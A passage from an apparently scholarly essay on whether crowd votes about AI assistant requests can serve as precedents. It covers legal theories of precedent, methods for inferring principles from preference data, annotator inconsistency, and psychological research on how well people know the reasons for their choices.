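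Caputo proposes that the public first choose the principles. A language model would then write borderline cases for each principle, and people would decide them and could explain why. A case that involved several principles would go to people who had chosen different ones. If they reached the same outcome, it would count as an incompletely theorized agreement and serve as a fixed point for later cases. The proposal is attractive because it would show where people agree on an outcome despite disagreeing about principle, but Caputo reports no trial of it. Such an agreement would also still leave open how to extend the outcome to a new case, because people would have reached it for different reasons.

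### Who gains from the choice

If later users decide the reason, the people who judged the original case have little authority over new ones. Two developers can tell the public that they are following the crowd's decision on one request, yet treat the old school friend's request differently. A developer who wants a cautious product can attribute the vote to lack of consent and refuse the friend, while one who wants a more helpful product can attribute it to the history of conflict and help the friend.

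Levi saw a similar danger in the way courts treat legislation. If a court can keep reinterpreting an unpopular statute, the legislature has no reason to amend it, and it becomes hard to tell who is responsible for the law. He therefore thought that once a court had given a statute a decisive reading, it should keep to it. A developer who can always find a more convenient reading of an old vote likewise has little reason to hold a new one. A written constitution may make this worse, because Levi observed that judges have more freedom with one than without one, since they can set aside their earlier decisions and return to the text. An AI company with both a constitution and a collection of votes could likewise set aside an inconvenient vote and return to its constitution.

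Defenders of the view reply that a reason given for one verdict must also fit the others. Suppose the crowd also voted to help a user who wanted to serve court papers on a witness to a car accident. The witness had not consented, the address was public, and the two had never met. A developer can then no longer say that lack of consent is enough to outweigh a public address and court papers, because that reason would have required the assistant to refuse this request too. The history of conflict must have been at least part of the reason for the verdict in the former partner's case.

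This constraint grows as votes accumulate, but there are ways around it. The developer could keep the consent reading and make an exception for witnesses, on the ground that they have a duty to give evidence. The courts Levi describes often made such exceptions. The developer could also dismiss the witness vote as a mistake, since neither Dworkin nor Henderson and Bench-Capon require a reading to fit every past decision. Even a reading that fits them all may not be good enough. Early in the welfare example, a rule that paid everyone under 30 would have matched all the outcomes so far, but Henderson and Bench-Capon expect judges to reject it as arbitrary. They say that when two readings fit about equally well, the judge has to choose on other grounds.

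Past decisions also constrain only people who think they should be consistent with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that lawyers treat a conflict with an earlier decision as a reason to decide differently, while individuals often reconsider the question and may accept the inconsistency. Courts have appeals, opposing lawyers and published opinions to keep them consistent with earlier decisions. A company that interprets its own votes in private has none of these unless it sets them up.

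One safeguard would be to let the original judges, or people like them, overrule the reading. Caputo notes that Congress can pass a law to correct a court that has extended its earlier decisions in the wrong direction. Similarly, a developer could publish the reason credited to the former partner's vote and ask a crowd to vote on the school friend's request. That would return the decision to the voters, but the new vote would settle the request, and the old one would only have prompted the question.

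## Whether verdicts can single out one reason

A developer who has to fit one reason to several votes can rule out some reasons. For example, the vote to help serve papers on a witness ruled out the idea that lack of consent always outweighs a public address and the need to serve court papers. If further votes could rule out every reason but one, nobody would need to ask the voters for their reasons or choose an interpretation for them.

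### Two more votes on the former partner

The developer can put two altered versions of the former partner's request to the same voters. One leaves out the history of conflict (r2). In the other, the former partner has agreed to share the address, which removes r1. Everything else stays the same, including the public address (h1) and the court papers (h2).

| Vote when there was no conflict | Vote when the former partner consents | What outweighs h1 and h2 |
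| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | Help | Lack of consent by itself |
| Help | Refuse | The history of conflict by itself |
| Refuse | Refuse | Either one by itself |
| Help | Help | Only the two together |

The developer could have asked the voters for these four rankings directly. The votes don't show which ground a voter had in mind, since someone who accepts both may have thought of only one.

If the voters vote to help when there was no conflict, the old school friend's request is still undecided. That request involves no court papers, so lack of consent might still outweigh the public address. The developer would have to ask for a vote on that request to settle it.

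The table also assumes that a factor keeps its force when the others change. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, call a moral theory holistic if it rejects this assumption. They quote the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who points out that an act's illegality is usually a reason against it but can be a reason for it when the act is a protest against a law that should not exist. Something similar could happen in the case of the former partner. A history of conflict may make the court papers look like a pretext. Without the conflict, the papers become more convincing, and voters who then help have shown only that lack of consent doesn't outweigh convincing papers, though it might still have outweighed suspicious ones.

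Two votes are enough only because the developer has already narrowed the question to r1 and r2. Suppose instead that a rule may assign "refuse" or "help" to each of the 64 combinations of six factors, as long as strengthening the case for refusing never changes "refuse" to "help". There are 7,828,354 such rules. The vote on the former partner's request eliminates exactly half of them. That request has three features in favour of refusing (r1, r2 and the absence of a court order) and three in favour of helping (h1, h2 and no plan to go there tonight), so every rule that assigns it "refuse" has a mirror image that assigns it "help". No choice of request can guarantee that a vote eliminates more than half of the remaining rules, so in the worst case singling out one rule would take at least 22 more votes.

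Most of these rules are too arbitrary for anyone to hold, and a sensible developer would remove them before asking for any votes. But the grounds for removing them don't come from the verdicts, just as with Stone's many versions of the snail case.

### Explanations that no vote can separate

Some explanations seem impossible to tell apart only because of which cases were collected. Suppose that everyone in the developer's collection who had not consented to a request had also not heard about it. Then we can't tell from the votes whether consent or knowledge mattered. An invented request can separate the two if the former partner knows that the user wants the address but has not replied, and so has not consented.

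Some explanations apply to exactly the same requests, so no invented case can separate them. Someone who shares another person's address without consent arguably intrudes on that person's privacy and also makes a decision that belonged to that person. If both descriptions fit every such disclosure, a voter who objects to the intrusion and one who objects to the lost decision will always vote alike. More votes can show how far the objection extends, for instance to phone numbers or dates of birth, but not which of the two reasons the voter had.

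Dietrich and List show how general this problem is. They represent a moral theory as the properties that matter in each situation and a relation specifying which sets of properties outweigh which others. Together, these two parts produce a verdict on every choice. An option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every other available option.

Different theories can produce the same verdicts. One of Dietrich and List's examples is ethical egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own interests. On one version, only Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing, and only Ben's matters when Ben is choosing. On another, the same thing matters whoever is choosing, namely the chooser's own welfare. Both versions always give the same verdict about what someone should do. Dietrich and List prove that whenever a theory in their framework treats different properties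 as relevant in different situations, another theory gives the same verdicts while treating the same properties as relevant in every situation.

Verdicts can still exclude some types of explanation. Dietrich and List use the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest. A guest offered a large, a medium and a small piece of cake can politely take the medium one, but taking it would be greedy if the large piece were missing. No fixed ranking of the pieces can produce both verdicts, because the medium piece would have to tie with the small one and also rank below it. Anyone who accepts both verdicts must therefore care about how a piece compares with the others on offer.

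Even this conclusion depends on which properties are allowed as candidates. If "being the medium piece when the large one is available" counts as a property in its own right, a theory can rank such properties to match the verdicts. Dietrich and List show that, with enough properties of this kind, a theory can reproduce any pattern of verdicts without explaining anything. They conclude that people have to settle which properties could plausibly matter before asking which ones do.

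The philosopher Jamie Dreier thinks the choice between theories matters little if they agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares about why an act is right should care which theory is correct. Dreier's view seems good enough for a developer applying precedents, because two explanations that agree on every possible request will never lead an assistant to different answers. The practical problem arises when explanations agree on the requests people have voted on but disagree about the next one.

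### Writing cases to order

Voters can expose such disagreements only if they see the right requests. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the University of Washington team uses GPT-4 to write these requests. The team gives the model a starting case, one feature that experts consider important, and the number of versions to write.

Their example starts with the mobile game company that wants a legal strategy and varies whether its advertising providers collect data. GPT-4 wrote three versions, in which the providers collect no data, collect it without sharing it with the company, or collect it and share it. Members of the public would then rate possible replies to each version for appropriateness and harm. If the ratings changed only when the providers shared their data, sharing would probably be what mattered.

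For the former partner's case, the developer could vary the history between the two people in the same way: they never quarrelled, they argued once, they stopped speaking, or a court ordered one to stay away from the other. This would show how serious the conflict had to be before voters began to refuse, which a yes-or-no factor like r2 can't record.

The method works only if the other details stay the same, and GPT-4 did not quite keep them the same. The original user asked in general terms what the company's legal strategy should include. All three new versions ask specifically about data or privacy law, advertising rules and users' consent. A change in ratings between the original and a new version could therefore be due to the narrower question. Feng and colleagues plan to let crowd workers edit the cases, mainly to catch nonsensical details, and these workers could also check for accidental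 changes.

Collecting more decisions of the same kind is a weaker substitute. In *Legal Rule Induction*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models sets of five to ten Chinese court cases that cited the same provisions and asked for the rules behind the decisions. The models received the courts' legal analysis as well as the facts and outcomes, with the statutory citations removed. Fan and colleagues compared the results with rules that legal researchers had drawn up for 216 sets. The cases in each set probably share many features, and a rule can mention any shared feature and still fit.

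Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a single direct prompt, found 75% of the rules that came from statutes but only 43% of the implicit ones, which reflect judicial practice or social norms. About 71% of the rules it proposed were correct. DeepSeek-V3 found 65% of the implicit rules, up from 48%, when it repeatedly checked its proposals against the cases and looked for gaps, but the share of its proposals that were correct fell from 63% to 57%. Newer models may do better, but these models had much more information than a crowd's votes provide.

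### Inverse Constitutional AI

A developer with thousands of old votes may want to look for reasons in them without collecting new ones. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this, which Bell and colleagues later compared with their own. Both methods group similar principles and test them on the comparisons, but in *Inverse Constitutional AI* a language model guesses the principles from the labels. The software picks one principle at random from each group instead of summarising the group. After testing, it discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top few.

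To test the finished list, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and asked the model to reproduce the original choices.

They first tried the method on artificial data for which they knew the reasons. One set of 30 comparisons followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method's lists of rules often came close to the true ones, and a model given these lists reproduced the choices better than a model without them. So the method can recover reasons when a few simple rules produced all the labels and the comparisons distinguish those rules from one another.

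Human labels were a harder test. On AlpacaEval, a public dataset of 648 comparisons, each labeled by four annotators, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them. Its preferences already mostly matched the annotators', so its success with the principles didn't show that they had captured the annotators' reasons. Findeis and colleagues then reversed all the labels, so that the model's own preferences would lead to wrong answers. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without the principles and 66% with them, which shows that the principles carried information about the choices.

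The method also found patterns that annotators might not endorse. A principle favouring numbered lists matched the choices made in 73% of the AlpacaEval comparisons to which it applied, and in 72% of those in PRISM, where people from many countries had talked to AI models about values and controversial topics. Findeis and colleagues warn that such a principle may only correlate with the choices, and that different lists of principles may explain the same data equally well. Their software displays a warning about this every time it produces a list of principles.

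### Readable features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues analyze the differences between the two replies before they look at the votes. They convert each reply to an embedding, subtract one embedding from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes this difference using a short list of features. They use 32 features for each dataset, of which about four are active in a typical comparison.

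A language model looks at five comparisons in which a feature is strongly active and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to new comparisons, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the results match its activity. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the chance that people choose a reply:

Pr(choose A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature reply A has than reply B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The coefficient β measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen, after accounting for length.

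Because the features come from the replies, Movva and colleagues can see which preferences a dataset can reveal. If both replies in every comparison reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the votes can't show which values people prefer. PRISM's replies came from 21 different models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected, a single model wrote replies with deliberately diverse values, and the replies differed more in content. A developer can check how the replies differ before paying anyone to vote.

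Movva and colleagues measured prediction by the chance that a method rates a case in which people chose reply A above one in which they chose reply B. Guessing scores 0.5. The readable features scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model, a neural network trained to predict the same choices without explaining them, scored 0.766. The features' improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of the reward model's.

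The features also varied greatly between datasets. Refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Arena. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. If a developer pooled the two sets of votes, there would probably be no single reason behind them.

### The same principles, applied differently

A list of principles gives no rule for cases where two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters by separating three jobs: proposing principles, deciding which reply each principle supports, and combining those decisions into a choice. They ran six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena), with 30 principles in each list.

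They compared several ways of combining the principles. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose a reply. Another took a majority vote of the principles, and a third used only the most accurate principle that applied. They also trained a decision tree, which checks a few principles in turn, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees. The table shows how often each method matched people's choices in new comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

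| Method of combining | Original principles | Refined principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model as judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language-model judge and the majority vote chose the same reply 73.4% of the time. Given their accuracy, they would have agreed about 53% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so sharing the list of principles made them agree more often. But in more than a quarter of the comparisons, the result depended on how the principles were combined.

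The judge's small lead in accuracy may not come from the list of principles. A language model can ignore a vague principle, add a consideration that isn't on the list, or resolve a conflict between principles in a way the list doesn't specify. Clifford and colleagues argue that some of the judge's accuracy therefore comes from the model rather than the written principles. GPT-4o's good performance on AlpacaEval without any principles supports this.

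The models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% with the refined principles. Leaving out GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest of the six, raises the average for the original principles to about 75%. More capable models might agree more closely, but even a single model asked twice gave the same answer only 80.5% of the time.

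Different lists of principles could be almost equally successful. On PRISM, principles proposed by DeepSeek v3.1 led to the right choice 65.7% of the time, and those proposed by GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favoured replies that showed understanding of the user's concern, dealt with relationships and stayed in character. GPT-4o-mini's list favoured replies that invited the user to say more, gave practical advice on cash flow and avoided mentioning earlier failures with a recipe. A developer who found only one of these lists could easily mistake it for the explanation of the votes.

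Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting borderline ones based on examples where they had succeeded and failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. One favours concrete details unless the user has asked for brevity, whereas an original principle favoured more specific hashtags. With the refined principles, the judge and the majority vote agreed 78.4% of the time, up from 73.4%, and the majority vote became nearly as accurate as the judge. Agreement between models on what a principle favours barely changed.

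The results do not show whether people's choices usually have one decisive reason. A lawyer looking for a ratio expects one consideration to have prevailed over the others. The method that follows the most accurate applicable principle works in roughly that way, while the majority vote adds up many small considerations. The majority vote was slightly more accurate, but the difference was within the margin of error, and with the refined principles the two methods made the same choice 86% of the time.

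### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A principle can predict choices well without having influenced any of them. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the comparisons, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the user's question, so the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant material. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

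Both explanations predict the votes in that dataset, but they differ when a user asks how to make a house more energy-efficient. A model that had learned to avoid sustainability would give a worse answer. Better accuracy on the old comparisons wouldn't reveal this mistake, just as it couldn't distinguish detail from tone in the flurk example.

Movva and colleagues found some connection between the active features and the reasons people gave. Their software was not given the written explanations in Community Alignment, yet a language model judged that at least one active feature matched the annotator's explanation in 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons. For four inactive features picked at random, the figure was 33.3%. The active features are therefore not just accidental correlates of the choices. But the high rate for random features suggests that a match was fairly easy to find. A match with a stated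 reason is also evidence of the reason behind the choice only if people report their reasons accurately.

For some purposes, the reason behind a verdict hardly matters. A model trained on votes can learn any pattern that predicts them, whether or not the pattern influenced the voters. To repair the Arena data, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 labels in comparisons where people had tended to choose an unsafe reply over a refusal, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. They didn't need to know whether the voters wanted the harmful content, disliked being lectured, or were testing the model.

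Someone applying a precedent needs to know the real reason for the verdict, because the features that accompanied it in past cases may not accompany it in a new one. Putting the patterns in words, as *From Weights to Words* (2026) does for the inferences of preference models, makes it easier to spot when such a feature has been mistaken for the reason. To correct the mistake, a developer needs votes on cases where the candidate reasons would lead to different verdicts, or evidence from the voters themselves.

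### How often people repeat their own choices

No list of principles can reproduce every vote if people vote differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had originally called the reply "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

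These figures allow a rough estimate of how many recorded choices a perfect explanation could match. Suppose each person has a settled preference in each comparison, and each answer matches it with probability p, independently of the other answer. Two answers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.80, so even a perfect account of people's preferences would match only about 80% of their recorded choices. The estimate is about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones.

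With so few comparisons, the overall figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 69% to 88%. It could also be too low, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as not choosing the same reply. If Clifford and colleagues' datasets are similarly noisy, the best possible score on them is far below 100%, but the 65% their principles reached is still well short of that best score.

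People are also inconsistent across similar questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same annotator gave to similar prompts. The typical annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs, and the typical annotator in the PluriHarms dataset did so on about a third. Not all of this is noise, since two similar prompts may differ in a detail that the annotator rightly thought important, just as a court may distinguish two similar cases. Someone who has only the scores can't easily tell whether a difference reflects such a detail or a careless answer.

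Noise also weakens the two-vote test for the former partner's case. If each of a voter's answers has an 80% chance of matching that person's settled view, both will match only 64% of the time, and the developer will pick the wrong row of the table more than one time in three. Asking about each altered request three times and taking the more common answer would raise the chance of finding the right row to about 80%, but only if the answers were independent, and people who remember their last answer may repeat it. The developer could use only requests on which the voter has a strong view, since those answers are more stable. However, the requests that would separate two closely matched reasons may be the ones on which people hesitate.

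## Whether the reasons people give are the ones that moved them

When votes can't show which of two reasons people acted on, the developer can ask them. Someone who voted to refuse the former partner's request might tick "lack of consent was enough by itself", which would also settle the old school friend's request. But the answer explains the original vote only if the voter knows why they cast it. Psychologists have tested this kind of self-knowledge since the 1970s, and people do much better on some versions of the task than on others.

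### Mistaken explanations

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

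In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

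People also credited influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

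Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by applying general theories about what causes such responses, rather than by observing the causes in their own minds. An explanation can still be right if the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who mentioned their mother's detergent may also have named a real cause, since the word pair may have worked only in combination with it.

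*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) further objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper who said that the right-hand pair of stockings felt softer might have described her decision correctly without knowing that its position had made it feel softer. For a precedent, the developer mainly needs to know what the voter counted in favour of refusing, and shoppers don't count position in favour of a pair of stockings. Such hidden influences can still make a verdict unreliable, but a developer can test for them. De Langis and colleagues randomised the positions of the two replies in their annotation study and found no bias towards either position.

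### Defending a choice one did not make

A stronger test is to ask people to explain a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had participants choose the more attractive of two faces and then explain the choice while looking at the picture. In three of the 15 trials, according to a later study, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand the participant the picture they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps as they happened. Some then justified their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

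Choice blindness also occurs with things people taste and smell. The dissertation *Choice Blindness* (2006) describes a supermarket experiment in which shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again and explained it. Before the second sampling, the researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

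Moral opinions are closer to the former partner's case. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. By the time participants turned back to the first page to discuss three of their answers, a paper slip had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing new wording that reversed the meaning of two statements. The ratings were unchanged.

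Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported, and found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Strong opinions gave only partial protection, since participants failed to correct 31.4% of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. Politically active people noticed more of the changes to statements about topical issues than to those about general principles.

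These experiments show that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, so a developer can't judge whether a rationale is true by how fluent it is. But the experiments don't show that people are wrong about their reasons for choices nobody has tampered with. Someone may know why they preferred one face and still trust an experimenter who hands them the other.

### Choice blindness among annotators

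In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of work that produces AI training data. Fifty annotators on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After ten of the choices, the next page showed a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of these ten cases, the page showed the reply the annotator had rejected.

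The annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. In one case, a user had asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. The annotator chose a reply that linked the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the annotator saw a reply that called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu also classified the justifications by the text they drew on.

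| What the justification drew on | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The reply that the annotator had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected reply on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise such as "Good response" | 71 | 35.5% |

This breakdown is more encouraging than the 91% figure. Among the 111 unreported swaps where the justification had specific content, 62% of justifications matched the reply the annotator had originally chosen. Many annotators apparently remembered what they had liked and wrote it down, even though they were looking at a different reply. Some also noticed more than they reported, since nine annotators objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of the classifying, and Wu acknowledges that having people check a sample would strengthen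 the results.

The generic answers may matter more to a developer than the invented ones. More than a third of the justifications identified no feature of either reply, so they would be useless as reasons even if they were sincere. The page also showed only one reply, whereas professional annotation tools often show both. A developer who wants accurate rationales should show voters both replies, the request and their vote when asking for the reason.

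Language models that judge replies have related problems. Wu asked 15 models to choose between replies and explain the choice, then told each model that it had preferred the other reply. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake. Wu then repeated the test with only the choice, and no explanation, earlier in the conversation. Four models accepted the false account significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Some models had apparently relied on the wording of their earlier explanations to spot the mistake. The best current models are newer than these and may do better.

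### People who knew what they had weighed

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can report their reasons. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then said how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

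The average correlation for individual participants was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which made their task easier, but the correlations remained high without those participants (0.75 and 0.82).

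The participants might have worked out their weights from their own choices, as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers' average correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something that their choices didn't reveal, so it is worth asking voters for their reasons even when a developer has plenty of their votes.

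However, the conditions were favourable to accurate reporting. The researchers had listed the attributes in advance and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The reports also covered a hundred choices together, whereas a rationale explains a single choice.

Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Some had weighed everything, while others had used shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute. Only 35% to 47% identified their method correctly, which is still better than the roughly one in six expected from guessing. The developer is partly asking the voters how they combined their reasons when he or she asks whether lack of consent was enough by itself or only together with the history of conflict. Voters may be right that consent mattered to them but wrong about whether it was sufficient.

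### Principles people cannot state

Some principles seem to affect moral judgments without appearing in people's explanations. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three of them:

- Harm caused by an action is worse than harm caused by a failure to act.
- Harm used as a means to a goal is worse than harm that is only a foreseen side effect.
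- Harm that involves physical contact with the victim is worse than harm that doesn't.

Participants judged pairs of cases that differed in one of these respects, then explained why they had judged the two cases differently. Their judgments followed all three principles. In their explanations, they generally appealed to the principles about action and physical contact, but not to the one about means and side effects.

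If the votes on requests for addresses depended on a distinction like the one between means and side effects, the developer could read every comment and still not find it. Asking the voters to judge altered versions of a case would be more likely to reveal it, because they would only have to respond to the difference, not describe it.

Sometimes people give no reason they are willing to defend. In unpublished work from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told participants about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once while travelling, using contraception. The researchers wrote the story so that the act would harm nobody, and an experimenter challenged every reason participants gave for condemning it. According to Stanley et al. (2019), 20% of participants said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and this rose only to 32% after the others had failed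 to justify their objections. Haidt used the term "moral dumbfounding" for keeping a moral judgment without being able to justify it, and took it as evidence that moral judgments come from feelings, with reasons added later.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that many participants did have reasons. Readers may not believe the story's stipulation that nobody suffers. Someone who thinks the siblings risked damaging their relationship has an ordinary reason to object, even if the experimenter refuses to accept it. Only three of the 14 people without such a reason disapproved, according to the central result as quoted in *lecture 03 handout*, from a course on moral psychology. Participants may also have taken "OK" to mean accepted by society.

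The reply weakens the claim that people commonly condemn acts for no reason, though 14 people are too few to show how rare this is. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a page of teaching notes, describes another of Haidt's experiments, in which participants who had to do a distracting task at the same time were more often dumbfounded, or unable to justify their verdicts, but reached the same verdicts. They may have been judging by feeling, or they may have had reasons they were too busy to put into words.

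Disbelief is also a practical problem in the former partner's case. A voter who thinks the user is lying about the court papers is judging a request from someone whose purpose is unknown. If the developer uses a form to ask only what outweighed the court papers, that voter can't answer accurately, because they don't believe there were any.

### Confirming reasons that a model has inferred

People may find it easier to recognise a reason than to think of one. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. A language model had first proposed reasons for choosing each side of many sample pairs and condensed them into ten dimensions for dilemmas, such as privacy and social harmony, and ten for films, such as emotional depth and the amount of action.

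Each participant made 20 choices. A third of the participants saw no reasons for their choices. The others saw three preferences suggested as reasons after every choice, covering the dimensions on which the two options differed most. Someone who had just chosen a violent thriller might read that they love intense action. One group could confirm or remove each suggestion, and another could move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love".

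The researchers then built two models for each person in these two groups. One used only the person's choices, and the other also used the person's corrections. They tested both models on choices left out of the fitting. Participants also compared a written profile from each model. In the table, a positive profile score means that participants preferred the one that used their corrections.

| Participants' task | Subject | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Average preference for the corrected profile |
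| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirm or remove | Dilemmas | +4.5 (p < 0.0001) | +0.47 |
| Confirm or remove | Films | −0.7 (p = 0.84) | +1.07 |
| Adjust on a scale | Dilemmas | +2.3 (p = 0.018) | +0.64 |
| Adjust on a scale | Films | +2.6 (p = 0.004) | +1.37 |

In three of the four groups, people's corrections helped predict their other choices. Among those who confirmed or removed suggestions about films, the corrections didn't improve prediction at all. Yet these participants clearly preferred the corrected profile, by a wider margin than those who did the same for dilemmas, and rated its predictions as more accurate.

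People can therefore endorse a reason that didn't move them. A person who confirms that they love emotional depth may be describing the films they admire, or the kind of viewer they would like to be, and still choose a comedy when offered one. If a developer had judged the film profiles by whether people approved of them, the corrections would have looked like a success. The same doubt applies to the values cards that most participants in the earlier trial felt represented them.

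The failure on films doesn't prove that the confirmed reasons were false. After 20 choices, the model may already have learned whatever the confirmations could add. In both studies, corrections helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and the advantage shrank as it got more. The live profiles and the later accuracy test also used different settings, so they don't describe exactly the same model. No group saw deliberately false suggestions, so the experiment can't show how often people would confirm a reason that had nothing to do with their choice, though the choice-blindness results suggest that some would.

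People can also be moved by a consideration they don't endorse. Some participants in the study by Cushman and colleagues recognised that physical contact had affected their judgments but doubted that it should. A developer may therefore get different honest answers from the same voter by asking "Why did you refuse?" and "What should count as a reason to refuse?"

### What annotators read before they choose

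De Langis and colleagues collected another kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on what people report. They used blurred text and mouse movements to record how annotators read 1,000 pairs of replies, with three annotators for each pair.

Annotators returned to a section they had already read in 54% of trials. They went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen reply last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting. Annotators who had already decided may also have been looking for something to say in the reply's favour. The order of reading is consistent with both explanations.

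Reading records can provide more evidence of how firm a verdict was. Annotators who reread were more likely to agree with one another, while those who went back and forth between the two replies were more likely to disagree. Annotators who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. A developer could use these signs to find votes that need a follow-up question, though the differences are too small to classify individual voters reliably.

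Annotators who reached the same verdict still spent time on quite different words, judging by their mouse movements. On a scale from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (exactly the same words), their overlap averaged 0.16, compared with 0.13 for annotators who disagreed. People can evidently reach the same verdict after attending to different parts of the text, although mouse movements are an imperfect measure of attention.

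A reading record works best for ruling reasons out. Suppose the request for the former partner's address mentions the history of conflict only in its last sentence, and a voter refuses the request without uncovering that sentence. The conflict can't have been that voter's reason, whatever the voter writes afterwards. If the voter reads about both the conflict and the lack of consent, the record rules out neither, as it did with the remark about mayonnaise.

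### When a stated reason binds whoever gives it

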